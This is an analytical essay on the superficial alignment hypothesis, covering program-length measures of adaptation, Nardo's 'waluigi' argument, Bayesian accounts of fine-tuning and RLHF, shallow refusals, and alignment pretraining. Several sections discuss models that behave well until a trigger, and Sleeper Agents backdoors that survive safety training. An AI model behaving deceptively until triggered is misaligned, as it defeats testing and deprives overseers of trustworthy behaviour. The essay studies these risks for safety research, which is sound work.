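Some of this dispute is about what it means to have an ability. A base model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts could be said to have the ability or to lack it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid the issue by measuring how much information someone must add to a model before it does a task well. They build the measure in four steps:

1. A task T consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. In GSM8K the inputs are school mathematics problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
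2. T_δ is the task of reaching an average score of at least δ, such as 90%.
3. C(T_δ), the task complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that achieves this without outside help. For GSM8K the program would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English and plan a solution.
4. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that achieves it when the program can also use a given model, θ. The model itself does not count towards the length.

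The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is high but C(T_δ | θ) is low. That is, these tasks are hard to program from scratch, but someone with a pretrained model needs to add very little.

No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers wrote many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Some give the model a prompt with a few examples, as URIAL does. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and others contain a small set of extra weights. The researchers compress any text using the model, so text the model predicts well takes up few bits. Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, small training sets among those of medium length, and extra weights among the longest.

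The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K with no help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Well over half of those bits are the Python script that runs the model, so the part that adapts it to mathematics is even smaller. These models were also at an earlier stage than the Olmo model Wang and colleagues used, before the later part of pretraining that contains so much worked reasoning. This is stronger evidence about what ordinary pretraining provides than the "Okay" result.

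Reaching a model's best score can take a far longer program. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its maximum on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete set of new weights. So pretraining made good performance possible, and post-training greatly shortened the program needed to get it.

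However, the post-training data for both models included GSM8K's training problems and material for IFEval, so part of the fall in program length may come from training directly for these tests. All the lengths are also upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist that nobody has found. The researchers could not estimate C(T_δ), the program length without a model, so they assume, without measuring, that these tasks are complex.

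The definition does give a good answer to Raghavendra and colleagues, who took the hypothesis to imply that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance. The definition includes a target score δ, so steady improvement with more data doesn't count against the hypothesis. A task can require few bits for a fairly good score and many more for a better one. Olmo3-32B, for example, gets to 72.2% with 4,358 bits and to 78.4% with about 1.2 million.

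But the new hypothesis is harder to refute than the old one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short a program must be to count as superficial, or how high it must score, because they see no principled way to set either threshold. Two readers of the same curve can therefore disagree about whether it supports the hypothesis if one is impressed by 72.2% and the other insists on 95%.

The definition also drops LIMA's distinction between abilities and formats. A very short program counts the same whether it changes a model's tone or teaches it a new method of solving problems. The definition also ignores computing time, so a short program that trained a model for months would still count as short.

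## Whether a few examples can make a model safe

In the seventh remark of *MetaAI*, Nardo suspects that no simple fine-tuning or prompting can ensure that a model won't give harmful, false or deceptive responses, and calls this an "idiosyncratic opinion". The reasoning comes from Nardo's earlier LessWrong post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (March 2023).

### A speaker who fits every good example

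Countless people wrote the text that a base model learns from, so to predict the next word well, the model has to work out what kind of speaker it is dealing with. Nardo describes the model as holding many possible speakers in mind at once, each with a share of the total probability. When the model reads some text w, the share of each speaker X changes roughly according to Bayes' rule:

P(X | w) ∝ P(X) × X(w)

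Here P(X) is speaker X's share beforehand, and X(w) is the probability that X would have written w. The model then chooses its next word from a weighted average of what all the speakers would write.

Some of these speakers are harmful, and some of the harmful ones behave well until a particular moment. Nardo calls such a speaker a "waluigi", after the Nintendo character who is Luigi's villainous counterpart. A waluigi would have written every polite answer in a fine-tuning set, so those answers are no evidence against it.

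Suppose a base model gives an honest speaker a share of 90%, an openly harmful speaker 9%, and a speaker who deceives until triggered 1%. The honest and deceptive speakers are equally likely to write any good example, and the openly harmful one never would. The first good example eliminates the openly harmful speaker and leaves the other two in a ratio of 90 to 1, so the deceptive speaker's share becomes 0.01 / (0.90 + 0.01) = 1/91, or about 1.1%. Further good examples don't change that ratio, so the share is still 1/91 after a million of them.

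This 1.1% is the approximate chance that the deceptive speaker takes over the reply when the trigger appears. It is not a failure rate, because the model behaves perfectly until then and a tester would find nothing wrong. If the deceptive speaker does take over, the honest speaker's share drops to zero, because an honest speaker would not have written the reply.

The argument depends on the trigger. If the deceptive speaker misbehaved at random in 1% of its responses, 1,000 good examples would cut its share to about one in two million. A commenter on the earlier post made a similar point against Nardo's conjecture that long conversations always end with the waluigi in control. If Luigi always writes "A", the waluigi writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely, then every "A" doubles the odds in Luigi's favour, and the chance of ever seeing a "B" never rises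 above 50%. Nardo accepted that the commenter might be right about the maths, and relied instead on waluigis that each wait for a different trigger phrase. Remark 7 depends only on this narrower version.

### What counts as sufficient

One commenter called remark 7 a non-sequitur because the superficial alignment hypothesis was never about "ensuring" good responses or "eliminating" bad ones. Nardo replied that the remark was aimed at the corollary, and that if the corollary is false, so is the hypothesis. But Nardo conceded that the LIMA paper never defines "sufficiently". Perhaps Zhou and colleagues would be satisfied with a model that responds safely 80% of the time, as LIMA did.

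This is a large concession, because a speaker with a 1.1% share hardly matters if the standard is 80%. The argument also has little to do with small training sets, since if it works, it applies to any number of good examples, including Alpaca's 52,000. It depends on a claim close to the hypothesis itself, that fine-tuning selects among speakers the base model can already imitate. Someone could therefore accept that post-training is superficial and conclude that it is unsafe for that reason.

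In the comments, Nardo thought it fine that the LIMA paper uses "alignment" to mean doing what users or developers want, with no mention of existential risk. Another commenter replied that this use and the one common on LessWrong require very different degrees of reliability. To a developer, "99.7% aligned" might mean that 99.7% of responses are good, while to someone worried about catastrophe it means 99.7% confidence that the model will always be safe, regardless of who uses it, how often, and with what intentions. If a bad response could kill everyone, the first would be horrifying, since about one response in every 300 would be bad. The commenter would gladly accept the second, given good reason to believe the number.

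If each response independently has a 0.3% chance of being bad, the chance that 1,000 responses are all good is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. To be 99.7% confident that a million responses would all be good, a developer would need a failure rate of about three in a billion. A test on LIMA's scale is far too small to establish that. Even 300 good responses out of 300 would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, and they would be weaker evidence still about failures that occur only in response to a trigger.

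### Whether fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule

Nardo's argument assumes that a model contains a mixture of speakers. This is trivially true in one sense, because anyone can split a set of probabilities over text into a mixture in endlessly many ways. Nardo acknowledged this problem in a comment on the earlier post and hoped to find a principled way to choose among the splits. Without one, the deceptive speaker might only be a way of describing the model's probabilities, with nothing inside the network that corresponds to it.

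The argument also assumes that fine-tuning changes the speakers' shares as Bayes' rule would. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes ordinary supervised training as minimising the KL divergence between the training set and the model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The base model is where training starts, but it doesn't appear in this objective. Two models that reproduce the examples equally well get the same score, even if one of them would misbehave after a trigger. The objective therefore gives no reason to expect the deceptive speaker either to disappear or to stay at 1/91.

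Suppose that the three shares in the invented example come from three adjustable scores through a softmax, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, then changes the scores in small steps to make the good examples more likely. It raises the honest speaker's score much faster than the deceptive speaker's, because the honest speaker starts with a larger share. By the time the openly harmful speaker has fallen from 9% to 0.1%, the deceptive speaker has also fallen, from 1% to about 0.1%. A speaker's share can therefore shrink even if the speaker fits all the good examples. This calculation doesn't predict how actual models will behave, because a real network has billions of parameters that all its behaviours share.

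Nardo's argument seems stronger against prompts such as URIAL. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the sample answers in it can only be evidence about who is speaking.

### Whether RLHF escapes the problem

Nardo thinks that RLHF and Constitutional AI could in theory escape this problem because they "break the predictor-ness of the model". Nardo had earlier argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that RLHF would fail too, since a deceptive speaker would give the raters the answers they wanted. By the time Nardo wrote remark 7, RLHF had worked much better on GPT-4 than Nardo expected, and so had Constitutional AI on Claude.

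The mathematics favours Nardo's earlier view. In the usual form of RLHF, developers train a model π_θ to maximise

J(θ) = E[r(x)] − β × D_KL(π_θ, π0)

The first term is the average reward r(x) of the model's outputs. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π0, and β sets its strength. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model under this objective is

π*(x) = π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

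where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates, rewrites the objective as β log Z − β × D_KL(π_θ, π*). The first part is fixed, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π_θ equals π*.

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For any two outputs x and y, it follows that

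π*(x)/π*(y) = π0(x)/π0(y) × exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the outputs keep their relative odds. A reward model scores text, so two speakers who write the same text get the same reward. RLHF is therefore no better than fine-tuning at favouring the honest speaker over one who is waiting for a trigger.

RLHF does have a practical advantage, because the model produces its own responses and gets a low reward for the bad ones. Suppose the trigger comes up in training and the harmful reply scores 4β less than the good one. The odds of the harmful reply then fall by a factor of e^4, or about 55, from 1 in 90 to roughly 1 in 4,900. That is a big improvement, though no finite penalty would bring the odds to zero. RLHF also requires developers to find the situations in which the model misbehaves. The formula doesn't cover prompts that never come up in training,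 where the model's behaviour depends entirely on how it generalises.

Without the penalty term, the best model puts all its probability on whichever text scores highest. That would break the model as a predictor, but Korbak and colleagues treat it as a failure because the model loses its fluency and variety.

All this describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that the Bayesian account describes what training converges towards, but notes that the explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account doesn't explain some regularities in RLHF experiments. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that RLHF models are worse than base models at predicting ordinary text, even after further fine-tuning to restore the skill. That fits Nardo's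 phrase about predictor-ness, but a Bayesian update towards a narrow range of high-scoring text would probably have a similar effect.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and found that the behaviour could survive later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A few months later, researchers at Anthropic reported that simple classifiers could detect from such a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. The first result supports Nardo's claim that a hidden speaker can outlast fine-tuning, but not the suggestion that reinforcement learning gets rid of it. It also doesn't show whether ordinary pretraining produces such speakers, because the researchers trained these ones in themselves.

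### Refusals near the surface

The evidence on open misbehaviour is more direct. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of post-training they could reproduce by changing only a model's output layer, the final step that turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. They count whatever this recovers as superficial. They took Llama-2 base models, froze every layer except the output layer, and trained that layer to match the token probabilities of the official chat versions.

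They then compared five versions of each model. The harm rate is the share of harmful responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The other two columns show accuracy on school mathematics problems and the share of truthful, informative answers on TruthfulQA. All figures are percentages, with the 7-billion-parameter model first and the 13-billion-parameter model second.

| Version | Harm rate | Mathematics | TruthfulQA |
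|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66 / 80 | 3.7 / 6.6 | 34 / 23 |
| With URIAL | 7 / 5 | 4.9 / 17.7 | 41 / 50 |
| With LIMA | 84 / 82 | 5.8 / 11.4 | 42 / 51 |
| New output layer | 0 / 0 | 14.0 / 22.6 | 66 / 55 |
| Official chat model | 0 / 0 | 23.0 / 32.4 | 68 / 71 |

The new output layer recovered all the improvement in safety, but on average only 58% of the improvement in mathematics. In one example, the model with the new layer set out a bakery bill in clear steps but added the amounts up wrongly, while the chat model got the sum right. By this measure, the changes post-training makes to safety are more superficial than those it makes to reasoning.

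LIMA's approach left both models more harmful than their base models, probably because nearly all of LIMA's examples show an assistant doing what the user asked. URIAL, which has one refusal among its three sample answers, brought the harm rate down to 7% or less. A few examples can evidently teach a model to refuse openly harmful requests if enough of the examples are refusals. Nardo was right about LIMA's examples, but these results don't support a general rule that small sets of examples fail to make models safe.

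However, AdvBench tests for the openly harmful speaker in the invented example, not the one who waits for a trigger. The questions used to train the output layer also came from the same four collections as the test questions. A harm rate of zero therefore falls far short of justifying the commenter's 99.7% confidence that a model will always be safe.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to define "superficial" as only what an output layer can learn. When they applied the method to Olmo3-7B on school mathematics, it gave neither short programs nor high accuracy compared with their other ways of adapting the model. Their objection weakens the conclusion that reasoning is deep, because a short prompt may bring out abilities that a new output layer can't. It weakens the safety result less. But an output layer is large (Llama-2-7B's has about 131 million parameters), so even in the safety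 result, "superficial" describes where the model changes rather than how much information the change takes.

Chen and colleagues also found that the base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of a response, and that the new output layer removed nearly all of this early difference. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had similarly found that safety training mainly changes how a response begins, which leaves the later part poorly protected. They made models more robust by training them on responses that start badly and then recover into a refusal. This remedy is itself fine-tuning on examples, so what the examples show matters a great deal.

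### Whether pretraining sets the odds

If a model's behaviour depends on the speakers in its pretraining text, changing that text should change the behaviour, even after post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

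The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers based the synthetic documents on the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and held out the 1,503 drawn from textbooks. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
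| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This supports Nardo's view that pretraining sets odds which later training doesn't erase, even though the later training here was over 2,000 times the size of LIMA's. But the model that had read about badly behaved AI also did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, which fits that view less neatly. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier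 for post-training to correct.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found that the effect faded on more realistic tests. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and trained copies of it on 230,000 of the same documents. One copy's documents were about well-behaved AI, and another's were about badly behaved AI. The researchers then gave both copies, and one that hadn't been trained on the documents, reasoning training but no safety training.

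On the multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the earlier study. In ordinary chat, the two sets of documents had similar effects, and both copies trained on them did at least as well as the untouched copy. On agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly, and further reinforcement learning mattered more than which documents a copy was trained on.

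OpenAI describes these results as early and suggests that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few, or that the documents were added too late in training. Timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of base-model training. The kind of test probably matters more, since choosing the better of two described actions is close to what the documents depict, but most of them don't cover coding agents with an incentive to cheat.
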